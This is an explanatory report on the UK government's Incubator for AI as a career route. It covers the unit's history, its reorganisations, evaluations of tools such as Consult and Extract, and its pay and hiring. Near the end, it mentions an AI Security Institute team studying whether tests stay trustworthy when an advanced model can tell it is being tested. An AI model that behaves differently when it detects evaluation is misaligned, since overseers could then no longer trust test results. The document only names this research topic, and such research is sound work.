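# The UK Incubator for AI (i.AI) as a government career route for technologists

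## What is the Incubator for AI, and where does it sit in government?

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) is a UK government unit that builds AI tools for public services. Its engineers, designers and product managers write software for civil servants, councils, schools and the health service. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, announced the unit in November 2023. It has moved within government several times since, and it is not clear which department it belongs to after the latest reorganisation in July 2026.

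A British government department is what most countries call a ministry. It is headed by a senior minister and runs an area of policy, such as health or defence. The Cabinet Office is the department that coordinates the others for the prime minister, whose own office is known as Number 10 or Downing Street. Civil servants are the politically neutral staff of departments and their agencies, and they stay when the ministers change. Teachers, nurses, police officers and council workers are public employees but not civil servants. The UK had 520,440 civil servants in late 2025, according to *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the Institute for Government, a think tank. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which describes itself as "the digital centre of government", runs shared systems for other public bodies, such as the payment service GOV.UK Pay and the single sign-in GOV.UK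 One Login.

i.AI builds tools for public services, while the AI Security Institute (AISI), with which it is often confused, tests advanced AI models for danger. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. An engineer at i.AI might work on software that turns a council's old planning documents into digital maps, while a researcher at AISI might test whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. AISI's focus on safety dates from its forerunner, which the government gave the job of leading AI safety research, with an initial £100 million, in a 2023 announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. i.AI does some testing too. Its home page in July 2026, *Building a Better Britain with AI*, lists a benchmark for whether AI tutors teach safely and keep to the curriculum, but this checks whether a product is fit for a classroom,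 not whether a model threatens national security.

### Why Dowden wanted a small team of experts

Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2023) records the unit's first mention in Parliament, on 23 November 2023. Asked about his responsibilities, Dowden briefly mentioned "a new AI incubator made up of a team of technical experts". Outside the chamber, he called it "a crack squad" and hoped it would help government "deliver better outcomes with fewer inputs", according to Global Government Forum's *AI key to ‘transform productivity’ of the civil service* (2024). The unit was to have up to 30 people and £5 million.

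"Fewer inputs" partly meant fewer civil servants. *Dowden* (Markson, 2024) reports the minister's reasoning from a briefing with journalists. The civil service had grown because of the pandemic and Brexit, and the government wanted to cut 66,000 jobs. Dowden thought using software to take over routine administration was the only lasting way to reduce headcount. The unit's first five areas of work were welfare fraud, the asylum backlog, health, education services and civil service reform.

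In *Deputy Prime Minister speech on AI for Public Good*, given at Imperial College London on 29 February 2024, Dowden explained why the government needed its own engineers when it could have bought software. He argued that most uses of AI in the public sector come down to four jobs: spotting fraud and error, helping the public find their way around services, managing casework and automating internal processes. Since departments share these jobs, a tool for one could often serve another, provided that somebody was looking across all of them. A central team could also make sure that systems worked together, and could challenge the costs and timelines of projects before the money was spent. He conceded that nothing in government would match the private sector's depth in AI, but claimed that the state gets more from the technology if some of the people who understand it work inside government.

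ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team* reports that Dowden described one of the unit's first tasks as finding out which government systems already held data in a usable form and which needed updating first. This work is hard for an outside supplier to do across many departments at once.

Dowden backed the argument with control over funding. He said he had agreed with the Treasury, the finance ministry, that departments would get money for AI projects only if they worked with i.AI. On paper, this made a team of 30 a gatekeeper for AI spending across government. The rule does not appear in i.AI's 2026 account of itself and may have ended with the government that made it.

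The civil service union PCS immediately objected to the headcount argument. Its general secretary, Fran Heathcote, told Markson that cutting 66,000 posts through AI would in practice mean letting software decide citizens' cases in welfare, tax and justice. She wanted employers to share the gains with workers through shorter hours and better pay. In his speech the same day, Dowden said that AI should make suggestions and people should make decisions, which addresses the concern about software judging citizens but not the one about jobs. The cuts did not happen. The Institute for Government found that the civil service grew by another 1% in the year to autumn 2025 and stood 35% above its 2016 low. This is weak evidence against i.AI's tools, since a few dozen engineers could hardly have changed the size of the civil service much in two years. But it does mean that the reason ministers stressed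 most in 2023 is a poor guide to what the unit went on to do.

### Its roots in Number 10, and the expansion of 2024

Laura Gilbert, the first director of i.AI, was the founding director of 10DS, the data science team in 10 Downing Street, from September 2020 and created i.AI while still in that job, according to the Vector Institute's *Laura Gilbert*, a speaker's biography. 10DS also hosted the hackathon where a civil servant came up with the idea for Redbox, the first project whose code i.AI made public, according to *Welcome to the i.AI* by Bew (2024), who was the unit's head of strategy.

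An earlier Cabinet Office software team, the Incubator for Automation and Innovation, also used the initials i.AI. It dates from 2022 and built prototypes to automate civil service work, according to its *About us* page. *Whitehall set to bring in AI and data experts*, a government news story from July 2023, reports that the minister Jeremy Quin promised to make the team permanent. Four months later Dowden announced the Incubator for AI. It is unclear how much of the first team went into the second, but older references to "i.AI" may well be about the earlier one.

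In the February 2024 speech, about three months after the launch, Dowden said the unit would grow from 30 people to 70. He pointed to ten pilots (limited trials with real users) and wanted the ones that worked to spread as fast as possible. Bew later said the 40 new posts were for people to bring products "to scale across government".

At that point the government had pilots under way but little evidence about results. In *UK Government doubles down efforts to deploy AI across the public sector* (2024), techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the money but asked how progress would be evaluated and how the public would learn what the fund had paid for. It also doubted that the plan could succeed unless the government dealt with its record on large digital projects and kept buying from private firms. Because techUK represents suppliers, it has an obvious interest in the government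 buying from them, but its question about evaluation was fair.

### What the mission was, and what it became

Dowden's speech gave the unit two aims, to save money and to deliver better public services. When i.AI started a blog that summer, Bew's statement of the mission no longer mentioned saving money. It was to "harness the opportunity of AI to improve lives, drive growth", and deliver better services. (The post is dated 5 July 2024, the day after a general election, but it places the team in a department it joined only after that date, so someone must have revised it.) The unit's website still had the same wording in September, when Trendall (2024) quoted it in *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* and described the unit's method as testing ideas quickly and building tools jointly with officials in departments and the wider public sector. An undated recruitment profile,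 Welcome to the Jungle's *Incubator for AI, Department of Science, Innovation and Technology*, describes the unit as helping departments to "harness the potential of AI".

By July 2026, the Incubator for AI's *About us* gave the unit's mission as "to pioneer transformative applications of AI for the public good". The mission no longer mentioned growth, and its focus had moved from departments, the unit's original customers, to citizens. "Pioneer" had also replaced "harness", which made doing something first part of the job. On the home page, Keir Starmer, prime minister until that summer, praised the unit for taking on the challenge to "prove that governments can innovate".

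The Incubator for AI's list of projects changed in the same direction as its mission statement, which would be weak evidence on its own. In 2026 its home page grouped its work under planning, education, government and frontline services. Of the five priorities set in 2023, health and education remained, but welfare fraud and the asylum backlog had no headings of their own. The home page may not show everything the team does, so the missing subjects don't prove that all work on them stopped. Labour's taking office in July 2024 can't be the whole explanation for the change either, because the older wording was still in use that September.

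### From the Cabinet Office to the Government Digital Service

i.AI started with a foot in two places, the Cabinet Office and Downing Street. This suited a unit whose minister ran the first and whose director worked in the second. The Labour government that won the July 2024 election moved it to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), along with GDS and the Central Digital and Data Office, another of the Cabinet Office's digital teams. Peter Kyle, who became DSIT's secretary of state, had hinted at the move shortly before the election, as Say, in *Government digital functions move to DSIT*, recalled. The idea was to have one digital centre of government instead of several teams. The announcement ran ahead of the paperwork: in a written answer of 25 July, Clark (2024), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, told Parliament that ministers had not yet confirmed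 a timetable for transferring the staff. Feryal Clark was a junior minister there.

In January 2025 the government merged i.AI into a new, larger GDS. GOV.UK's page *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* lists the other merged bodies as the old GDS, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Geospatial Commission, which dealt with location data. Biometric Update's *New plan, but same name for UK’s ‘digital centre of government’* also includes the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. i.AI kept its name and website but became a team inside GDS, which was itself part of DSIT. This put it lower in the hierarchy than when it had sat with the prime minister's office.

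Gilbert left the same month. The next leader on the public record is Liam Wilkinson, whose title was head of AI incubation when he spoke to Californian officials in November 2025, according to the California Department of Technology's *The United Kingdom is Building AI for the Public Good* (2026). From January 2026, Wilkinson sat below Kalbir Sohi, a former Spotify product director and the government's first chief AI officer. Sohi's job was to oversee the AI teams at GDS and lead the testing and scaling of AI across government, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government appoints first chief AI officer* (2026).

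### The break-up of DSIT

On 22 July 2026 Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor as prime minister, abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. According to the Cabinet Office fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), GDS moved to the culture department, now the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI. Science and innovation went to the business department.

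The same fact sheet announced an AI Taskforce at the centre of government. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gave the details. The taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and leads AI adoption across the public sector. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet. It is modelled on the pandemic's Vaccines Taskforce, a small unit with direct access to the prime minister. In August the government put a senior official, Ollie Ilott, in charge of the taskforce, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported.

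The Cabinet Office did not mention i.AI in either document, and no official source available by December 2026 states where the unit now sits or who leads it.

The safer assumption is that i.AI moved to the culture department with the Government Digital Service (GDS), which it had been part of since January 2025, because nobody announced a decision to separate them. But i.AI may instead have gone to the Cabinet Office, which took on public-sector AI adoption, work that closely resembles i.AI's. The division of responsibilities is also unclear from GDS's own records. Until 19 July 2026, the job description of Emily Middleton, one of its directors general, included "the public sector adoption of AI". She began a successor post the next day, and its description is blank.

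Other official pages don't settle where i.AI sits now, because many describe an earlier structure of government. GOV.UK's page on the merger still places the Government Digital Service (GDS) inside DSIT, although the department "existed until 2026", according to a separate notice, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. i.AI's own site listed it under DSIT in early July, which was correct at the time. GDS's *Innovation and prototyping*, a page of the government's digital roadmap from before the break-up, lists i.AI as a GDS team with a Cabinet Office email address, but i.AI had already left the Cabinet Office by then, so the address doesn't show where the unit is now.

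AISI's position is much easier to establish. It was named as moving to the centre of government, and the official who runs the AI Taskforce was one of its founding directors, according to his government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be the taskforce's security adviser. Nobody has published a comparable link between the taskforce and i.AI. Applicants to i.AI may want to ask which department would employ them and whether the unit reports to GDS or to the taskforce.

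## What has it built, and do the tools work?

i.AI's best-documented tool is Consult, which sorts the public's answers to government consultations. In a consultation, officials ask anyone with an interest to comment on a policy, often in their own words. The government runs about 600 a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital maps, is the next best documented. i.AI did the main tests of both tools itself, and it has published much less about its other tools.

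### How Consult sorts responses

Without Consult, officials read some of the consultation responses and list the common themes. They then train a team to read every response and mark which of those themes it contains. Departments often pay consultants to do this, which can cost up to £100,000 and take months, according to i.AI's case study *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

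Consult gives most of the work to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Anyone can download the code that does it, *ThemeFinder*. It takes one consultation question at a time and prompts the model in stages:

1. The model notes the tone and position of each response.
2. It reads the responses in batches and suggests themes.
3. It merges themes that overlap.
4. It rewrites the themes' names and descriptions so that they are clear and consistent, and can cut the list to a set number.
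5. It goes back through all the responses and assigns each one to one or more themes.

People check the results at two points. Before the last step, officials who know the policy read the proposed themes alongside example responses, and merge, split, add or reword the themes. Afterwards, reviewers see each response next to the themes Consult assigned to it and use tick boxes to correct any errors. A dashboard then shows how often each theme came up.

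### How accurate is Consult?

i.AI measures accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two fractions. Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. The formula is F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall). If a reviewer picks themes A and C and Consult picks only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. i.AI scores each response separately and takes the average.

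Makinson, Lowe and colleagues ran the first live test of Consult on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures (*Consult Evaluation*, 2025). Six officials divided the responses between them and checked them all. i.AI then tried Consult on a call for evidence from the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry in England and Wales. Two groups of reviewers checked a sample. The results are on i.AI's *Insights* page and in the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. In the largest test, 125 people checked 87,738 answers to a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on disability benefits (*Consult Evaluation*, 2025).

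| Consultation | What people checked | F1, Consult against a reviewer | F1, reviewer against reviewer | Themes left unchanged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government | Over 2,000 responses | 0.76 | Not measured | 60% | Makinson and colleagues |
| Water Commission | A sample of 50,114 responses | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | 64–69% | UK government; *Insights* |
| DWP | 87,738 answers | 0.816 | 0.710 | 73% | *Consult Evaluation* |

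The scores don't quite support the government's announcement that Consult was at least as accurate as people, because the reviewers were correcting Consult's suggestions, not choosing themes from scratch. When two people separately edit the same draft, each version will usually end up closer to the draft than to the other person's version, even if the draft is mediocre. So Consult could agree with reviewers more than they agree with each other without being any better than they are. Reviewers changed more than a quarter of Consult's answers in the DWP test, so they weren't simply accepting whatever it suggested. But a test in which people chose themes without seeing Consult's would be more convincing.

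Another problem with the DWP comparison is that i.AI measured how well reviewers agreed with each other in a first phase, but took Consult's headline score from a second, after officials had given more feedback on the themes. In an annex on responses from a campaign website, Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against the two reviewers in the first phase, slightly below the 0.48 they scored against each other. In the second phase it scored 0.86. A jump that large suggests that the score depends heavily on the test conditions, though i.AI found the result encouraging.

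There is better evidence that Consult gets the order of themes roughly right, which matters more to a minister than exact counts. In the DWP test, correcting its errors moved common themes by an average of only half a place in the ranking. i.AI also found that Consult performed almost equally well on answers from disabled people (0.819) and people without a disability (0.815).

Consult's clearest weakness in the Scottish test was missing themes. Reviewers marked 793 answers as "Other", while Consult marked 47. Some of the reviewers' 793 were mistakes, and officials later found that Consult's first, longer list had covered most of the missing themes. Approving the themes had exhausted the officials, and it got no easier with practice. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not scale. In the later DWP test, reviewers found that only 4.5% of answers fitted none of the themes.

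### How much time and money does Consult save?

In the water case, Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking. These are actual figures from one project, but the task was easier than "50,000 responses" suggests. Over 48,000 of the responses came through four campaigns, according to the Independent Water Commission (2025). Two of the campaigns, with about 4,100 responses, did not follow the questionnaire, so the commission considered them separately. Its experts also personally read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities.

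The saving depends on how much people check. At 20 seconds an answer, people can check about 4,000 answers in 22 hours. Checking all 87,738 answers in the DWP test would take more than 460 hours at the median speed of 19 seconds. The UK government said in 2025 that officials would soon stop checking every response in major consultations, although they would still review the themes. The Scottish reviewers also wanted to stop checking every response, but did not yet trust the tool enough. The public may have views on this change too. In 18 discussion sessions that i.AI ran with the charity Nesta, 144 people broadly supported Consult, and human oversight was one of the things they liked.

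The gain from ThemeFinder may be modest for a small consultation. When i.AI's own department, DSIT, used it on 800 responses about digital inclusion, officials found the main themes faster but still had to read every response to write their report.

Ministers' larger numbers are forecasts. The government says Consult could save 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million, but this is its estimate of what all such analysis costs now, so Consult would have to replace all of that work, including the checking. i.AI says the tool is 400 times cheaper than existing methods, but it seems to have compared £240 with a consultant's top price of £100,000 and left out the cost of the 22 hours staff spent checking.

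By 2026, Consult had supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, according to the UK government's digital roadmap. The roadmap says it saved tens of thousands of hours and "millions of pounds", but doesn't show the calculation. Even if each consultation had cost £100,000, all 38 would have cost £3.8 million, so saving millions would require most of them to have been expensive. i.AI plans to offer Consult to all central departments from 2027, after more testing. For now, it has closed the tool to new consultations and keeps a waiting list.

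### Extract: useful drafts of old planning records

English councils hold about 190,000 to 240,000 planning documents of the types that Extract handles. They cover conservation areas, which protect the character of historic places, Article 4 directions, which remove the right to make certain changes without planning permission, and tree preservation orders. Many are scans of old paper maps. To digitise one, an officer has to find the place, trace the boundary and type in the details, which takes between 15 minutes and two hours.

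i.AI built Extract with the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) to produce a first draft. The tool finds the map in the document, uses landmarks and road names to place it on a modern map, traces the marked areas or trees, and converts them into coordinates. It also copies out text and dates, including handwriting. The officer then corrects the draft and exports it.

For its *Extract evaluation*, published in May 2026, i.AI worked with over 30 planning authorities and ran the tool on 413 documents that already had digital records. It counted an area as good if it overlapped with the existing record by at least 80%, and a tree order as good if at least 80% of its trees and zones were roughly in the right place. On that basis, i.AI expects about two-thirds of drafts to need only minor edits. The success rate was 81–89% for conservation areas, 58–72% for tree orders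 and 40–58% for Article 4 directions. Old maps and rural areas with few landmarks caused most of the problems. Over three runs, 64% of documents had good results every time, 14% only sometimes and 22% never.

Extract does best on conservation areas, where councils need it least because the national planning data platform already has 86–88% of them. The platform has only 16–20% of tree orders, which make up most of the documents. The test used only documents that someone had already digitised, so the remaining ones may be harder.

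Extract produces a draft in about two minutes. MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) compares this with up to two hours by hand, but an officer needs another 5 to 20 minutes to check even a good draft. Allowing for checking and bad drafts, i.AI estimates a total time saving of 40–55%. It has low confidence in this figure because it watched only a few users under test conditions. It also assumed that a bad draft saves no time, which is probably too pessimistic.

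The UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* promises that Extract will give the average council a one-off saving of 255 hours. This is based on i.AI's estimate that digitising 600 documents would take 260 hours instead of 515. Across all 348 authorities, the saving would total about 89,000 hours. The government also said Extract would "slash" the 250,000 hours a year that officers spend checking old documents, but i.AI did not measure that work.

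i.AI opened Extract to every English council on 4 June 2026. Two weeks later, 50 authorities were using it, or about one in seven, and they had processed over 1,000 documents. Before the launch, MHCLG's *Extract* (2026) described preparations to run the service on the ministry's own systems. i.AI also planned to publish the code by the end of the year.

### The planning-decision tool is still a prototype

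Ministers announced Extract together with Augmented Planning Decisions, a much less advanced tool that helps planning officers decide householder applications, such as those for extensions. It summarises the application, finds the relevant policies and gives an initial assessment, and the officer makes the decision. Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the AI company Faculty are developing it under an £8.2 million contract from MHCLG, with i.AI as a partner.

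The promised cut from eight weeks to four is a target. Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils began testing the prototype in May 2026, and according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), this stage is meant to find out whether it helps planners at all. MHCLG was due to decide at the end of the summer whether to add nine more authorities for a year. A national rollout could start in 2027 if the results are good.

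### Redbox, Minute, Caddy and Lex

In early 2025 the government grouped several of i.AI's tools under the name Humphrey, after the senior civil servant in the television comedy Yes Minister. UKAuthority's *DSIT unveils Humphrey AI package for civil service* describes Redbox, Minute, Lex and Parlex, which searches parliamentary debates. Consult was also in the bundle, but Caddy was a separate project with a charity.

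**Redbox** was a secure chatbot that helped civil servants summarise documents and draft briefings. It had 5,330 users at its peak, but i.AI lists no evaluation of it, so it is hard to know how much time it saved. i.AI closed it in December 2025, after Microsoft Copilot and similar products had started to do the same job inside software departments already used, often under existing contracts. The code is still public. Dennen's *From Redbox to DBT Assist* says the Department for Business and Trade had spent two years developing its own version, which continues as DBT Assist.

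**Minute** records meetings and writes summaries, mainly for council staff such as social workers. Over 400 people in 22 councils tried it in 2025. *Community led innovation in local government*, by the Local Government Association, reports that some users told i.AI it halved their note-taking time, and that it cost about 50p a meeting to run. The association represents councils and helped run the pilot. The time savings are users' own estimates, with no comparison group, so the UK government's claim that officials save an hour of admin for each hour-long meeting needs better evidence. Minute is still in use, but other departments are taking it over. The Ministry of Justice built Justice Transcribe from it and had extended it to 1,000 probation officers by October 2025. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government is turning it into Local Transcribe for councils.

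**Caddy** helps advisers at Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice on problems such as debt and housing. It searches trusted sources, shows where each answer comes from and has a person check answers when necessary. In a randomised controlled trial, it halved advisers' response times and doubled their confidence in their answers, according to i.AI's *Building better frontline services*. This is a stronger design than anything i.AI has published for Consult or Extract, but the trial summary leaves out the number of advisers and who ran the trial. Over 40 local offices use Caddy and more than 70 are waiting for it. The aim is to reach all 250 in England and Wales.

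**Lex** helps officials search and summarise UK law dating back to 1267. *i.AI builds knowledge graph of UK legislation* (Say, 2025) reported that i.AI has also mapped how laws refer to and amend one another. i.AI still listed Lex as a current project in July 2026, but has published no user numbers or evaluation.

### Why pilots struggle to spread

Extract was one of the AI Exemplars, a set of public-sector AI projects that the prime minister chose for central support. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (June 2026) reviewed the first year. GDS had helped run the programme, so the review was internal, but it was fairly frank. It found that departments could run good pilots, but that spreading them was slow and took a lot of staff and money. Teams struggled to show early on that their tools were worth having, and ran into procurement rules and poor data.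 Departments also kept duplicating each other's work. GDS decided to back fewer, larger projects and to deal with the shared obstacles centrally.

i.AI has clearly been slow to scale its tools. Consult had its first live test in February 2025 and will not be open to all central departments until 2027 at the earliest. Even Minute's six-week trial ran into delays, because 41% of the councils took over a month to complete internal checks on matters such as data protection. Extract scaled faster, reaching every council about a year after Keir Starmer announced it.

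Procurement has been less of an obstacle for the tools i.AI builds itself, because councils got Minute and Extract for free. The planning-decision tool needed a contract, but new procurement rules let MHCLG judge working prototypes as well as paperwork, and the process took about three months from tender to contract. The obstacle for Redbox was that departments already had contracts with a competitor.

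i.AI wanted to build Medguard, a tool to help pharmacists spot dangerous prescriptions, but poor data stopped the project. The team published a study instead, in which the AI caught every known problem in 277 cases but found all the relevant issues and recommended the right action in only 46.9%. Extract, by contrast, exists because councils' data is so poor.

i.AI's habit of publishing its code has made duplication cheaper without ending it. The Ministry of Justice and MHCLG could both start from Minute, but there are now three transcription tools to maintain. Consult has a near neighbour as well. Planners in Greater Cambridge developed their own AI tool for handling comments on local plans, and MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes a pilot to see whether it works for other councils.

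## Whom does it hire, on what terms, and where do they go next?

i.AI hires most of its staff from outside the civil service, according to the Incubator for AI's own description in July 2026. An AI engineer who joins now can expect a two-year contract and between £85,000 and £145,000 a year, far more than most civil servants earn. Even so, the unit took until 2026 to reach about 60 people, and it is still short of the 70 that Dowden promised in February 2024.

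### The work and the skills

Engineers at i.AI mostly build products on top of existing AI models. i.AI's main 2026 advertisement, *Applied AI Engineer*, describes a job that starts with quick prototypes to test whether an idea works. Engineers then adapt a model to the task and measure its accuracy, speed, cost and fairness. They also work with product managers to turn vague government problems into tasks a model can do, as the team did when it built Extract to handle councils' paper maps. They write mainly in Python, TypeScript and JavaScript, and can use all the latest models.

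i.AI looks for people who have already released AI products, write code that others can maintain and know how to test AI systems. It asks for a master's degree or PhD, but accepts equivalent experience in industry. Applicants for the more senior posts should also have deep expertise from "a frontier lab or similar leading organisation", and be able to win over officials who aren't technical. Few people in Britain can have all of this, and i.AI encourages those who don't meet every point to apply anyway.

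Senior engineers at i.AI keep writing code. In May 2026, i.AI advertised for a Head of Applied AI Engineering who would lead the team and spend more than half their time on technical work.

The unit also hires other kinds of staff. In July 2026 its *Careers* page listed vacancies for a product manager, a user researcher, a business analyst, a strategy manager, a recruiter and someone to help new staff settle in. These jobs can pay much less. A junior strategy post, *Strategy Officer (HEO)*, offered £36,735 to £43,020.

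In the advertisement for the strategy post, which closed on 6 September 2026, after the break-up of DSIT, i.AI described itself as part of GDS. This is the best sign so far that it moved with GDS to the culture department, although recruiters often reuse old text and the advertisement doesn't name the parent department.

### Contract, interviews and security clearance

The applied AI engineer job is a 24-month contract based in London, Bristol or Manchester, with some work from home. i.AI invites applicants to ask about the fixed term, so it may be flexible. Staff get 25 days' holiday, rising by a day for each year of service, and up to 39 weeks of parental leave on full pay.

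Candidates go through some or all of these stages:

1. a short first conversation
2. a technical test to do at home
3. an interview about the test
4. an interview with a wider group from the team
5. a final interview with senior staff

This process is closer to a technology company's than the one i.AI used two years earlier. When i.AI hired a *Lead Applied AI Engineer* in autumn 2024, it could first filter candidates by their personal statements. Those who passed had an hour to study the code of a Python app before presenting their answers. A panel then scored them on standard civil service "behaviours", such as "Delivering at Pace", for which i.AI suggested preparing examples in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result). i.AI still listed behaviours in its July 2026 advert for a *Lead Full Stack Engineer*, who builds both the parts of an application that users see and the parts they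 don't.

Engineers must also get Security Check (SC) clearance, which the government uses for people who need regular access to secret material. i.AI sponsors the application, so nobody needs clearance beforehand. But candidates should normally have lived in the UK for at least two of the past five years, which is likely to exclude most people applying from abroad. The full stack job is open only to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and some EU and other nationals.

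### How the pay works

Civil service grades set the base salary, which is too low to attract many experienced AI engineers, so i.AI adds a technical allowance. This is ordinary pay rather than an expenses budget, as AISI's *Careers* page explains about its own version.

The applied AI engineer job has four pay levels. The last column shows the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97% of the base salary.

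| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 | about £12,800 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 | about £16,800 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 | about £20,700 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £71,525 | £73,475 | about £20,700 |

At Level 7, the allowance makes up just over half of the £145,000 salary. Because the allowance doesn't count towards the pension, the employer contributes about £20,700 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the same percentage applied to the full salary. Moving from Level 6 to Level 7 raises pay by at least £10,000 but doesn't increase the pension contribution.

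i.AI pays its other engineers on a different scale, and the pension makes the two closer than they look. The full stack engineer's base salary in London is £74,605 to £82,860, with an allowance of up to £22,600, so the most they can earn is £105,460. An applied AI engineer at the bottom of Level 5 earns almost the same, £105,000. But the full stack engineer at the top of the scale gets a pension contribution of about £24,000, compared with £16,800 for the AI engineer, and i.AI mentions no fixed term for the full stack job. The *Lead Cloud Platform Engineer, AI Platform*, who runs the systems that i.AI's products depend on, has the same London starting salary but a smaller allowance, and can earn up to £90,756.

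A top engineer at i.AI can earn more than its director. In August 2025, DSIT's *Director, Incubator for AI* (2025) listed a salary of £100,000 to £130,000 for a director who would act as the unit's chief executive.

### Why i.AI was short of staff

i.AI barely grew for most of a year. It had 43 full-time equivalent staff in September 2024, as the junior minister Feryal Clark told Parliament in a written answer, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*. By the beginning of June 2025 it had 46 employees. Part of the reason was the general election of July 2024. In October, in a second answer also called *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, Clark said that i.AI had paused recruitment before the election and would resume "shortly".

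The slow hiring left much of the budget unspent. i.AI used £5 million of its £12 million in the financial year to March 2025, including £3.7 million on salaries. The Financial Times reported these figures after a freedom of information request, according to the technology site Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025). DSIT blamed the underspend mainly on "delays in recruitment" and told the press that finding the best people takes time. It also said it didn't recognise claims of hiring problems, which is hard to reconcile with its explanation for the underspend.

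Unfilled posts can't directly account for all of the £7 million. The average salary at i.AI was £67,300, so expanding the team from 46 to 70 would have cost about £1.6 million a year, plus pensions and other costs. The rest may have been for projects that the extra staff would have worked on. i.AI's budget was also meant to pay for developing the Humphrey tools, as Clark explained in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Without a breakdown of the original budget, it isn't clear how much of the money was reserved for unfilled posts.

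i.AI didn't lack applicants. Nearly 250 people applied for a recent set of jobs, according to the Financial Times's unnamed source. The harder part was probably getting the right ones to accept and start. The average salary was almost double the civil service median of £35,680, but Fudzilla compared it with starting pay of about $238,000 for software engineers at OpenAI. Figures like that probably overstate the gap for someone who wants to stay in Britain, because much of the best-paid AI work is in America. Still, i.AI sees AI companies as competitors for staff. When it advertised for a *Senior Talent Partner*, a recruiter, in July 2026, it described the risk of losing good candidates to "a frontier AI lab or a well-funded start-up".

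The team had grown to about 60 by May 2026, and the Incubator for AI gave the figure as "60+" in September. Advertised pay for AI engineers also rose. In July 2025, Welcome to the Jungle listed a technical job at i.AI for £67,100 to £103,900. The 2026 scale for applied AI engineers starts about 27% higher and ends about 40% higher, though the jobs aren't exactly the same. The top of the full stack scale is only slightly above the 2025 maximum, so the rise seems to have gone mainly to AI specialists. i.AI probably took the new scale from AISI, which offered the same totals in an older advertisement, *Cyber Security researcher*, when its base salaries were lower.

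Higher pay may have helped the team grow, but i.AI was changing how it recruited at the same time. In spring 2026 it advertised for a Sourcing Partner to join a new headhunting team, which would approach engineers directly. There doesn't seem to be a later public figure for average pay, so it is unclear how many people earn the new salaries.

### The Meta-funded fellowship

i.AI has also brought in engineers whom it doesn't pay for itself. In July 2025 the government launched the Open-Source AI Fellowship with $1 million from Meta, the owner of Facebook. The money went to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Fellows would join i.AI for 12 months from January 2026, and the government would publish what they built as open-source code, as reported by Horton (2025), in *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government*.

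The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) asked for people who could develop specialised AI models or build secure systems. One suggested project was an assistant that could process sensitive documents without the data leaving government computers. Another was a planning tool trained on UK law and policy.

Meta's involvement creates a conflict of interest, because the company was paying for engineers to build government tools, possibly with its own product. The government's launch announcement, *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, named Llama as an example of what the fellows would use. Llama is Meta's family of AI models, which others can download and run themselves. Meta (2025) argued that open models would free the government from relying on closed systems from overseas companies. Meta is also an overseas company, but a department that has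 downloaded a model can keep running it even if Meta changes its plans.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, defended the fellowship by stressing practical results and Britain's need for its own capabilities in areas such as national security. His remarks, as printed in Horton's publication, Think Digital Partners, did not address Meta's influence. The terms offer some protection. The Turing Institute runs the programme, and publishing the code lets outsiders see which models the tools use and replace them. Neither measure stops a donor from influencing which problems or models get attention.

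The government had recruited the fellows by January 2026, when TechInformed reported that they would focus on road repairs and AI for secure networks. Their year is due to end around the start of 2027, and there is no clear public account yet of what they have finished.

### Choosing between i.AI and AISI

AISI, another option for engineers who want to work on AI in government, has the same pay levels as i.AI for many technical jobs, but the work is quite different. For example, AISI advertised a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* job on its Model Transparency team, with applications closing in June 2026. The team studies whether people can still trust tests of advanced AI models when a model may be able to tell that it is being tested.

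| | i.AI: applied AI engineer | AISI: research engineer or scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Building AI tools for public services | Researching how to test and monitor advanced AI models |
| Experience wanted | Releasing AI products and testing how well they work | Research on large language models, or engineering to support it |
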